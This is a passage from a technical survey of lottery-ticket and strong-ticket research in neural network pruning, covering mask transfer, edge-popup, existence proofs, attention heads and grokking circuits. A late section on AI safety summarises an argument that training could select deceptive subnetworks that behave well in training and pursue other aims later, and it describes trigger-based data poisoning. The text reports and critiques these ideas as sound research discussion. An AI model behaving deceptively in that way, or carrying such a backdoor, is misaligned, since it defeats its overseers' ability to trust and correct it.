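To find out why retraining returns to the region, Paul and colleagues kept the mask unchanged and moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance that pruning would have moved them. Training still led to the same region whenever pruning would have worked. So the few thousand steps before the rewinding point largely determine where training will end, and the mask lets training get there with fewer weights.

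On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found error barriers between the least and most pruned matching networks, even though there was none between each network and the next. Adnan and colleagues attribute such barriers to weakened signals in the mixed networks.

### How much one round can remove

The same picture explains why pruning has to proceed in rounds. Removing more weights leaves a slice with fewer dimensions that is also further from the trained solution, so it is more likely to miss the region. Paul and colleagues estimate the limit by treating the loss near the solution as a bowl and the slice as randomly oriented. If D weights remain, the share f that one round can remove must satisfy

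f < (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

Here R is the distance that pruning moves the network, λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and ε is the acceptable increase in loss. The radius rᵢ is how far the network can move in direction i before the loss rises by ε, so it is larger in flatter directions.

If all the radii equal r, the limit is 50% when pruning moves the network a distance r, 20% at 2r, and 10% at 3r. Since removing more weights also increases the distance, a single large cut soon exceeds the limit.

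The formula was fairly good at predicting when random deletion would fail. The share of weights that could be removed fell from round to round because the loss became more sharply curved as weights were removed. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more than the formula allowed, since the smallest weights tend to lie in flatter directions. By adjusting the share removed in each round, Paul and colleagues reduced ResNet-18 to 9% of its weights in seven rounds instead of eleven.

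### Moving signs and masks to a new network

If signs and a mask are enough to lead training back to a solution, they should also work with starting values that had no part in finding them. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) tested this in *Find a Winning Sign*. They pruned a network repeatedly without resetting its weights and recorded a signed mask, with −1, 0 or 1 for each connection. They then applied the mask to a new random network, keeping that network's weight magnitudes but replacing the signs.

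At first, the signed mask did little better than the mask alone on CIFAR-100. The cause was the normalisation layers, which rescale signals using a small number of learned values. These values start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so a signed mask does not capture how training changed them. When Oh and colleagues kept the trained normalisation values and randomised the sizes of all the other weights, the network performed about as well as the original pruned one.

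Their solution, AWS, makes the network less dependent on those values. During the pruning rounds, it randomly mixes the learned normalisation values with their starting values, so the network learns to work with any values in between. The table shows ImageNet results for new random networks trained with each kind of signed mask.

| Network | Weights left | Full network | Ordinary signed mask | AWS signed mask |
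|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 58.6% |

With AWS, the new networks were about as accurate as the pruned networks that supplied the signs. On the smaller image datasets, the new networks were also linearly connected to the pruned ones, or nearly so. The weaker results with ordinary signed masks are hard to reconcile with those of Gadhikar and colleagues, who recovered full accuracy from signs while keeping only 10% of ResNet-50's weights. The two groups used different pruning methods and training settings, either of which might explain the difference.

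Transferring a mask without its signs is harder, even after reordering it to match the new network's neurons, as Adnan and colleagues did. The table compares their reordered masks with the original tickets and the unaltered masks. All the networks start from weights saved at epoch 10 of full training, and width is given as a multiple of the standard width.

| Network | Weights left | Original ticket | Reordered mask | Unaltered mask |
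|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, width 1 (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-20, width 4 (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-20, width 16 (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50, width 1 (ImageNet) | 10% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 65.5% |

Reordering recovers about half of the loss in the wider ResNet-20 networks but only about an eighth in the two standard-width ones. Neurons are harder to match accurately in narrow networks and on ImageNet, so these figures may understate how much of the loss comes from misalignment. But when training started from step 0 with 3% of the weights kept, reordering gained less than 0.2 percentage points at any width.

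Unlike ordinary tickets, networks with reordered masks do not all relearn the same solution. In standard ResNet-20 networks with 10% of their weights, each network with a reordered mask was nearly two points less accurate than a ticket. Yet five of these networks combined reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for five combined tickets.

### Searching for the mask directly

All these masks come from networks trained to the end. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* describes a way to find one much earlier. Concrete Ticket Search trains the full network briefly, for 7.5 of 160 epochs in the case of ResNet-20, and then freezes the weights. It gives each connection a probability α of being kept and multiplies the connection's weight by

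s = σ((logit(α) + noise)/τ)

where logit(α) = ln(α/(1 − α)), σ is the function that reverses it, and τ is ⅔. The value of s lies between 0 and 1, usually near one end, so it approximates a yes-or-no choice while still allowing gradient descent to adjust α. The most successful version makes the sparse network's predictions resemble those of the frozen full network. At the end it keeps the connections with the highest probabilities and trains them normally.

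| Network | Weights left | Concrete Ticket Search | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 1.8% | 81.7% in 7.9 minutes | 83.5% in 78.7 minutes |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.7% | 74.0% in 7.9 minutes | 68.3% in 95.2 minutes |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.3% | 58.8% in 7.9 minutes | 55.7% in 108.3 minutes |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 10% | 66.3% in 20.7 hours | 71.3% in 35.2 hours |

Concrete Ticket Search is faster than rewinding throughout, but more accurate only when very few weights remain, where both methods fall far short of the full ResNet-20's 92.1% accuracy. At sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy, the search is less accurate. On ImageNet, the experimenters also removed about 54% of the weights in each round of rewinding, instead of the usual 20%, to save time. By the reasoning of Paul and colleagues, such large cuts could have made rewinding look worse than it is.

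Shuffling the mask within each layer made the networks less accurate, so the choice of individual connections matters. Shuffling does not reduce accuracy for several older methods that prune before training, so their masks seem to contribute little beyond the proportion of weights to keep in each layer.

None of this is necessary if the only aim is a small, accurate network. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) gradually pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 during a single training run, without resetting any weights. With 15–30% of the weights left, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's.

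### What the discrete choices owe to training

A signed mask records which connections survive and whether each is positive or negative. If 27% survive, this takes about 1.1 bits per original weight, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary stored weight. Yet in the ResNet-50 experiment of Oh and colleagues, this information was enough to bring a new random network within 0.6 percentage points of the full network's accuracy. The mask and signs largely determine which solution training reaches, and training can find suitable weight magnitudes again from the data.

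The choices come from training the full network. In ResNet-50, even most of the signs that matter are not settled at initialisation. We therefore cannot infer from a compact discrete description of the finished network that the random network already contained it. Reordering a mask requires training a second full network, and Concrete Ticket Search needs a partly trained network and a long search over the training data.

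Supermasks are the exception because they work with random weights that never change. For any pattern of signs, about half of a random network's weights match it by chance. A mask can delete the rest, so a large enough network may still have suitable connections without any weight changing sign.

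## Subnetworks that work without any weight training

On small image tasks, the supermasks of Zhou and colleagues came close to the accuracy of trained networks without changing any of the random weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. This is now called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, and such a subnetwork is called a strong ticket. Unlike a winning ticket, which only has to train well, a strong ticket has to work without any weight training. If the hypothesis is true, learning can be done entirely by choosing which connections to keep.

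A large random network could plausibly contain a subnetwork that works without training because it has so many subnetworks. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ of them. If each had a tiny chance q of being good enough, and these chances were independent, the probability that none of S subnetworks is good enough would be (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This argument does not show how large the network must be or how to find the right subnetwork.

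### The edge-popup algorithm

Because a mask cannot change gradually, Ramanujan and colleagues' algorithm, edge-popup, gives every connection a score that can:

1. Draw random weights and freeze them. Give each connection a random score s.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of connections with the highest scores and switch off the rest.
3. Run a batch of training images through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
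4. Update the scores of all connections, including those that are off.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 is the difficult one. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the loss does not change and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which treats the yes-or-no choice as if it were the score itself when computing the gradient. For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

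s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · wZ

where α is the learning rate, I is the total input to v, w is the frozen weight and Z is the output of u. The product wZ is what the connection adds to v's input, or would add if it were on. The score rises when this contribution pushes the input in the direction that lowers the loss. In other words, it rises when ordinary gradient descent would have made the weight larger in magnitude.

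For example, suppose a layer can keep only one of two connections into a neuron, and both carry a signal of 1. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.5 and their scores are 0.30 and 0.32, so the layer keeps the second. If the loss falls by 1 per unit of extra input and α is 0.1, the scores become 0.35 and 0.27. The first connection then replaces the second, and the neuron's input rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such swaps lower the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough, but this does not guarantee a good final mask.

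They tested edge-popup on ImageNet, keeping 30% of the connections. Every random weight in a layer had the same magnitude and a random sign.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101, random weights | 13 million | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
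| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

The subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a trained network of about its own size, as the conjecture requires, but fell 4.8 points below the trained full Wide ResNet-50. With normally distributed random weights, the subnetwork reached only 68.0%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when 30% to 70% of the connections remained. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Strong tickets found this way are therefore much denser than the sparsest winning tickets of Frankle and Carbin. When the number of kept connections was fixed, wider networks did better because they offered more connections to choose from.

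Edge-popup is still a form of training. It uses gradient descent and the same images to adjust one real number per connection, and it generally takes at least as much computation as ordinary training.

### Building a weight from random numbers

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that strong tickets exist. It shows that deleting connections from a much larger random network can make it imitate any target network. The larger network uses two random layers for each layer of the target.

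A target connection multiplies its input x by a weight w. In the random network, the signal passes through a hidden ReLU neuron with input weight a and output weight b, which gives b · ReLU(ax). If a and x are both positive, this equals abx, so the path approximates the target connection when ab is close to w. A second path with a negative a does the same for negative x. The mask deletes the other paths.

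This method's weakness is that a single path has to match each target weight. Finding a random number within ε of a given value takes about 1/ε attempts, so high precision requires a very large network. For a target with l layers of width d, the proof needs a random network of width roughly d⁵l²/ε².

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this dramatically by adding several paths together. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random candidates are 0.62, −0.85, 0.21, −0.33, 0.94 and −0.48. The closest single candidate is 0.21, which is off by 0.16. But

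0.62 − 0.85 − 0.33 + 0.94 = 0.38

is off by only 0.01. The same six numbers can also approximate other targets. For −0.20, the subset 0.62 − 0.33 − 0.48 gives −0.19.

Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles that count, so halving the error takes a fixed number of extra candidates instead of twice as many. Pensia and colleagues rely on a theorem that George Lueker published in 1998. Given at least C log(2/ε) random numbers between −1 and 1, where C is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −½ and ½ is within ε of the sum of some subset. Random numbers therefore do almost as well as the sequence ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, where choosing a subset amounts to writing the target in binary.

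For whole networks, the random network needs twice as many layers as the target, and its extra layers need a width of

C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

where ε is the allowed error in the output and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The target's width and depth appear inside the logarithm because errors accumulate, so larger targets need more precise weights. For a two-layer target of width 500, reducing both ε and δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the required width by only 26%.

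A counting argument shows that this is close to the best possible for shallow networks. A random network with m weights has 2ᵐ masks. There are roughly (1/ε)^(d²) distinguishable ways to set d² target weights to precision ε, so m must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε).

Pensia and colleagues also applied the construction to a trained two-layer network with 397,000 weights, which recognised handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, they searched a set of about 21 random numbers for the subset that best approximated it. The resulting network had the same accuracy, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required a trained network to copy.

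### The price of sparsity

The approximation in that experiment used 3.7 million random numbers, more than nine for every weight it replaced. In *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) point out that this is typical when the random network is only logarithmically wider than the target, because the ticket is then roughly as large as the random network. In Malach and colleagues' construction, the ticket is about the size of the target, but it comes from a vastly larger network.

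Natale and colleagues worked out what lies between these extremes by requiring each subset to contain exactly k of the n candidates. Leaving aside a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the number of candidates needed is proportional to 1/H(k/n), where

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

H is 1 when x is one half and 0.081 when x is 1%. Keeping 1% of the candidates instead of half therefore requires about 12 times as many candidates, but the ticket has only a quarter as many connections.

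The savings also depend on deleting individual connections. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a mask can only delete whole neurons, imitating a single ReLU neuron requires a starting width of at least order 1/ε, compared with order log(1/ε) for deleting connections. Each remaining neuron bends the network's output at a random place, and other neurons have to cancel every bend except the right one.

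Computers store weights with limited precision, so the target weights come from a finite list. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) proves that, in this case, a mask can reproduce the target network exactly. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) covers exact and approximate copies with one theorem and shows that the probability of failure falls exponentially as the random network becomes wider.

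### Strong tickets in attention

Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proof to the attention heads of a transformer. A head turns the vector x at each position in a text into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To decide how much position i should take from position j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j:

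(xᵢᵀW_Q)(xⱼᵀW_K)ᵀ = xᵢᵀ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼ

The two weight matrices W_Q and W_K thus act as a single matrix. In a random head, these two matrices can serve as the two random layers in the earlier proofs. The same method works for the matrices that determine what information the head passes on, so attention needs no extra layers.

For H heads and input vectors of dimension d, the queries and keys need a dimension of order d log(Hd^(3/2)) for a fixed error, regardless of the length of the text. The result extends to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which language models normally have.

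In a small test, the error was about 0.8e^(−0.06n) for queries and keys of length n, so 38 more entries reduced it tenfold. The proof also assumes that the random weights for queries and keys are multiplied by n^¼, which makes them unusually large. Otsuka and colleagues tested this scaling with edge-popup on three sizes of the language model GPT-2. Multiplying the weights by about 2.8, as the theory suggests, brought the loss closer to that of trained models, while much smaller or larger factors worked less well. The theory was therefore useful in practice, even though GPT-2 does not meet all its assumptions.

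### Better ways to find strong tickets

Finding the best mask is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Practical methods look for good masks instead, and two papers from 2026 present methods meant to improve on edge-popup.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through estimator. As in Concrete Ticket Search, they multiply each frozen weight by a noisy gate between 0 and 1, so the gradient is genuine. Their gate is

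z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

where μ is a number that gradient descent adjusts and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise allows a closed gate to reopen. A penalty on the probability that each gate is open, Φ(μ/0.5), encourages sparsity, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gates start at μ = 0.5, which makes them open 84% of the time. After training, the method removes the noise and keeps the connections with positive μ.

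| Network (CIFAR-10) | Method | Weights left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | Edge-popup | 50% | 88% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Relaxed gates | 9.5% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | Relaxed gates | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| ViT-base (transformer) | Relaxed gates | 10% | 76% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | Relaxed gates | 50% | 80% |

The gates match edge-popup with less than a fifth as many connections. However, 88% is below the 92% that the much smaller ResNet-20 reaches with trained weights, but above the 87.3% that a fully trained Swin-T reaches.

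*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the need to choose in advance what share of each layer edge-popup should keep. Even a three-layer network with 950 weights has over 18 million combinations of shares. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the shares chosen.

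Their solution adds one dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list. For example, in a layer with four connections and four dummies, if three dummies rank in the top four, only one real connection remains. Any number of connections can remain, so training determines the layer's density.

To reach higher sparsity, Christopherson and colleagues also kept less than half of the combined list. With 10% of the weights left, double-scoring reached 78.0% and edge-popup reached 77.7%. Double-scoring's main benefit is therefore that it needs less tuning.

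Their experiments also show that a mask can be good for training without being a strong ticket. SNIP, an older method that chooses connections before training, produced masks that gave only chance accuracy, about 10%, on untrained weights. Training the weights raised accuracy above 83%. Double-scoring networks started at 82.5% and improved only to 83.4%.

### Almost any target will do

The existence theorems show that, with high probability, a single random network contains approximations of every network of a given shape whose weights are not too large. If one of those networks adds correctly modulo 113, the random network contains an approximation of it, but also approximations of networks that give wrong answers. The theorems therefore cannot explain why training arrives at one solution instead of another, or why an addition network ends up with five frequencies.

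These results also don't describe ordinary training, which changes weights instead of deleting them. The proofs assume a target and show that a suitable mask exists, without any learning. Edge-popup and its successors provide evidence that gradient descent can find good masks, but they adjust scores while keeping the weights frozen.

The mask has to contain the information about the target. In Pensia and colleagues' experiment, each weight required about 21 yes-or-no choices, although specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes fewer than seven bits. The mask is discrete only in the sense that any number is discrete when written in binary. It need not be easier to read than the original weights, and replacing one weight with nine random connections probably makes a network harder to understand.

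A random network can also support a recognisable algorithm without any mask. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of a two-layer transformer at their random values and trained only the tables that encode its inputs and outputs. The model reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 199, and its embedding arranged the numbers in a circle. Zhong and Andreas call the solution similar to the clock. Its distance irrelevance of 0.88 supports this, but its gradient symmetricity, also 0.88, is closer to the published pizza network's.

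The trained tables steer the signals into a small subspace in which the random layers happen to perform the required computation. This computation is not confined to a sparse set of connections. Training leaves the middle layers' random weights unchanged, so inspecting those weights alone would not reveal that the network had learned to add.

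## Is the general circuit already present as a subnetwork at the start?

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and Nanda and colleagues favour a similar explanation of how circuits arise. The strongest form of this idea is that the random starting network already contains the general circuit and training only has to select it. The alternative is that training builds the circuit from parts that did nothing useful before.

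Strong tickets do not show whether the general circuit is already present at the start of training, because they work only after a mask has deleted the rest of the network, which ordinary training does not do. Several groups have therefore identified the important part of a trained network and traced it back towards initialization.

### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) did this for a task called sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, which the network has to learn to identify. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, was trained on 1,000 examples, and grokked.

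To find the neurons that mattered, they deleted those with the smallest input weights first, stopping before any prediction changed. At the end of training, this left six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The number was far higher during memorisation and fell at the same time as the test loss.

Until shortly before the jump in test accuracy, these six or eight neurons had about the same average weight norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while most other neurons' norms slowly shrank, and they soon determined the network's predictions on their own. Largely different neurons dominated during memorisation, and these grew slightly and then died out.

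A network can compute this product with eight neurons, one for each combination of three signs, but Merrill and colleagues designed one that needs only six. They speculate that their trained networks use something similar, because those networks also have six active neurons. Four neurons can be enough, but none of their networks learned that solution.

The winning neurons therefore did not start out larger than the others, but their initial weights may already have pointed in a useful direction. About 125 of the 1,000 random neurons would have any given combination of signs at the three relevant positions, so many were suitable candidates. Each also had 37 irrelevant input weights, which training would have to remove. Average norms cannot show how much of the result came from lucky initialization and how much from this later training.

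### Masks from before and after grokking

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) made lottery tickets from networks that grok. Their main network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result through 48 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 40% of 2,211 sums modulo 67, with each pair of numbers included in only one order. To make a ticket, they kept the largest 40% of the weights at a chosen epoch and reset them to their starting values. They then trained the ticket.

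In tickets made after the full network had generalised, test accuracy rose with almost no delay after training accuracy. Faster learning in general does not explain this, because heavily pruned tickets took longer than the full network to fit the training data. Minegishi and colleagues measured the delay as the time to reach 95% test accuracy divided by the time to reach 95% training accuracy. This ratio was lowest with 70% of the weights removed, and tickets with 90% removed could no longer generalise. Tickets also shortened the delay in a transformer and on other tasks, including sparse parity and handwritten digits.

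How well a ticket generalised depended strongly on when in training its mask was made. Minegishi and colleagues made a mask every 2,000 epochs, and tickets from masks made before about epoch 25,000 never fully generalised. The test accuracy of these tickets tracked the accuracy the full network had reached when it was pruned.

They also used the Jaccard distance to measure how quickly the mask changed. This is the fraction of weights kept by only one of two masks, out of all the weights kept by at least one. If two masks keep 100 weights each and have 80 in common, then 120 weights are in at least one mask and 40 are in only one, so the distance is 40/120, or 0.33. In the run they examined, masks changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was rising fastest.

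Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that structural change drives generalisation, although the timing alone cannot show which causes which. The set of largest weights was still changing when the network began to generalise. This is some evidence against the idea that training steadily strengthens one subnetwork from the beginning, but a subnetwork could exist without having the largest weights.

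A ticket also starts with a smaller weight norm and fewer connections than the full network, and either might explain its speed. To test the norm, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the full network's starting weights until their norm matched the ticket's. The scaled network still generalised much later than the ticket. To test sparsity, they removed the same share of weights at random or with SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, three methods that choose connections before training. These networks did worse than the full one, and some of the three methods did worse than random pruning.

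The choice of connections therefore matters. However, all these networks started from the same random weights, apart from the scaling, so the controls do not show whether the mask would work equally well with different starting weights.

### Whether the mask contains the answer

A mask made after grokking comes from a network that has already solved the task. The test answers were not used to make the mask, but it may still contain information about the solution learned in the first training run.

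The selection of weights can encode the answers to all 2,211 sums. Listing those answers takes about 13,400 bits. The embedding table alone has 67 × 500 = 33,500 weights, and a choice of 40% of them can carry about 32,500 bits.

The masks also contain traces of the solution. Minegishi and colleagues found periodic patterns in them that match the waves in the trained weights, while masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random pruning had no such patterns. For example, if a row of trained weights follows a cosine wave, the 40% with the largest magnitudes lie within 36° of a peak or a trough. A mask that keeps them has regular clusters of connections whose spacing depends on the wave's frequency. After the reset, the surviving weights have random values again, but their positions still reflect the wave. By epoch 2,000, the tickets' neurons had clearly periodic input weights, while those of the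 full network still looked random.

So the mask does contain part of the solution. The experiment shows that the network can learn the general solution quickly from its starting weights once the right connections have been selected, but not that those connections were special before training. The failure of the earlier masks suggests that finding them required training the full network.

The same problem affects another result, in which a ticket with 81% of the weights removed generalised perfectly without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight decay serves to find good structure and is unnecessary once the network has it. But the mask may have had the same effect as weight decay in advance, by removing weights that decay would have shrunk.

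In another experiment, they froze the weights of a network that had memorised its training data, then used edge-popup to learn which connections to keep instead of taking a mask from a finished network. The table compares this method's average test accuracy with that of ordinary training from the same point.

| Epoch | Weight decay, weights trained | Edge-popup, weights frozen | Edge-popup and weight decay, weights trained |
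|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

So deleting connections was enough to turn a memorising network into one that mostly generalises. The general circuit may already have been there, hidden by memorised answers. This is plausible because Nanda and colleagues found that their network generalised earlier in training when they deleted everything except the key frequencies. But edge-popup can also build a solution from random weights, so it may have constructed the circuit here. Either way, the frozen weights were no longer random, so the result is little evidence of what the network contained at initialisation.

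### Near-codes in networks that evaluate formulas

Bebchuk and Shavit could look for the circuit's parts at initialisation because their logical-formula task makes those parts easy to recognise. Each formula is true if all four variables in at least one of its clauses are true. For each neuron and clause, multiplying the weights by the matrix that encodes the inputs gives four numbers, one per variable. If all four are positive, the neuron responds most strongly when the whole clause is true. They call this pattern a code. Neurons that count against a "true" answer use a different code, with one positive number and three negative ones. A near-code has at most one wrong sign.

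In one representative run, they made a mask that keeps the largest 25% of the trained weights in the first layer.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained weights with the mask | 72.5% |
| Starting weights with the mask | 85.6% |
| Starting weights with the mask, after retraining | 96.3% |

The mask worked better on the random starting weights than on the trained ones. With only two possible answers, always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. Bebchuk and Shavit found that many of the codes appeared only when they applied the mask, which suggests that the mask did not just uncover a circuit that was already present.

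This is possible because each of the four numbers is a sum over all the neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and the encoding matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying each row by its weight and adding the results gives (0.8, 0.2, 1.0, −0.4), which is a near-code. Deleting the second weight changes all four numbers, giving (0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which is a complete code that no part of the neuron computed in the intact network.

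Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket as a set of locations (neuron-clause pairs) that are close to useful codes once a suitable mask is applied. They reject the description of a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights". Different masks can produce the same set of locations.

A second experiment measures how much of a head start these locations have. It compares masks that keep half of the first-layer weights in a network with 32 neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit made the ticket masks by pruning a trained network according to a measure of each weight's importance.

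| Network | Near-codes among all locations at the start | Near-codes among locations that later held a code | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 37.0% | 54.6% | 73.6% |
| Ticket, starting weights | 37.1% | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Ticket, weights from epoch 10 | 39.4% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Full network | 38.9% | 59.4% | 77.1% |

The ticket mask had no more near-codes overall than a random mask, but more of its near-codes were at locations that later mattered. Locations that started close to a code were more likely to end up with one, which supports selection. But about 40% of the final codes in the full network arose at locations that did not start as near-codes, so there is evidence of construction too. Near-codes also often occur by chance, since five of the 16 possible sign patterns have at most one negative number.

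The finished codes were often on different neurons too. A ticket reset to its starting weights recovered 53% of the full network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for a random mask. Recovery was higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted codes that appeared on any neuron. Competition is part of the reason. Neurons have trouble supporting many codes at once, and training was more likely to abandon near-codes on crowded neurons. In one run, a code moved to another neuron instead of becoming the fourth on its original one. A near-code's starting values are therefore not enough to predict what happens to it, because that also depends on what else develops around it.

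Bebchuk and Shavit also made masks without a finished network, ranking locations by how close they were to a code at the start or early in training. These masks recovered more codes than masks based on weight size, but were only slightly more accurate. They are better evidence that the starting weights matter, since they cannot contain information from the finished solution. But the ranking requires knowing the clauses, which a network normally has to learn from examples. Bebchuk and Shavit present the task as a model organism and do not claim that larger networks use the same codes.

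### Choosing a frequency, building the rest

For modular addition, the most direct evidence of selection is an animation by Eric Michaud, which Nanda cites in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work by Nanda and colleagues. The finished embedding arranges the numbers in a circle along two directions, and the random starting embedding already looks roughly circular along the same two directions. Nanda calls this his favourite piece of evidence, but adds that it is hard to distinguish a ticket present at initialisation from one that emerges by chance in the first 200 steps of training.

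Chance alone can produce a faint circle like this. Any list of 113 random numbers contains some of every frequency. In a random embedding with 128 numbers for each symbol, the size Nanda and colleagues used, every frequency has a pair of directions along which it forms a circle with a radius about 1.5 times the size of the noise. If training strengthens any one frequency along its existing directions, projecting the initial embedding onto those directions will therefore show a rough circle.

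The starting embedding therefore contains 56 faint circles, none of which yet performs addition. In the Yale researchers' analysis, initial size and phase largely determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but the phase alignment that makes the frequency useful develops during training. For this circuit, training seems to select a frequency that is already present and build most of the rest.

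### What selection would mean for AI safety

The question matters to some AI safety researchers. *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a post on the Alignment Forum, summarises Abram Demski's argument that if training selects from subnetworks that exist at the start, some of these may be deceptive. Such subnetworks would behave well during training and pursue other aims later. Developers could then not rely on methods that only avoid introducing deception during training.

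The post cites data poisoning as a reason to take this seriously. An attacker can add examples to the training data so that the network behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. On the selection view, the harmful subnetwork must have been present at the start for training to select it. But this argument assumes the selection view is correct, since training on poisoned data could also construct the harmful behaviour.

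A commenter on the post objects that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, because some interpretation of its physical processes as computations would yield one. The strong ticket theorems have a similar problem, since they apply to almost any target network, harmful or not. The safety argument depends on ordinary training being able to find and strengthen a harmful circuit, which the existence of a suitable mask does not establish.

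### The tangent-space version

John Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021) draws this distinction using the example of a dog detector. He finds it implausible that any neuron in a random network reliably responds to dogs, because there are far more possible functions than neurons. Simple features such as edge detectors are more likely. A strong ticket might recognise dogs after pruning, but in the intact network its neurons also receive signals from outside the ticket. If the activity of the ticket's neurons is then unrelated to dogs, gradient descent will not tend to strengthen them.

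To show how much pruning can do, Wentworth imagines a network in which several connections join every pair of neurons, with weights that are successive powers of two. Keeping only the ½ and ⅛ connections between two neurons, for example, gives a total weight of 0.625. A mask can turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful. Another commenter, Viliam, compares the claim that the circuit is already present to a sculptor's remark that the statue is already inside the stone, when all the information that distinguishes the statue comes from the carving.

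Wentworth replaces subnetworks with a different set of candidates, the network's tangent space at initialisation. It consists of all functions that the linear approximation from the lazy regime can produce, for any change Δθ to the starting weights θ₀. If the weights move very little, training roughly amounts to finding a Δθ that satisfies one linear equation per training example:

y = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀)

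where f is the network's output, ∇f is its gradient and y is the right output for the input x. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, there are far more unknowns than equations, so many solutions fit. In Wentworth's version, these solutions are the winning tickets, and training in effect picks one of them at random.

Demski asked whether this still implies that a dog detector exists at the start. Wentworth and a commenter called interstice answered that it implies only the weaker claim that some combination of the output's sensitivities to all the weights distinguishes dogs from other things, even if no neuron responds to dogs.

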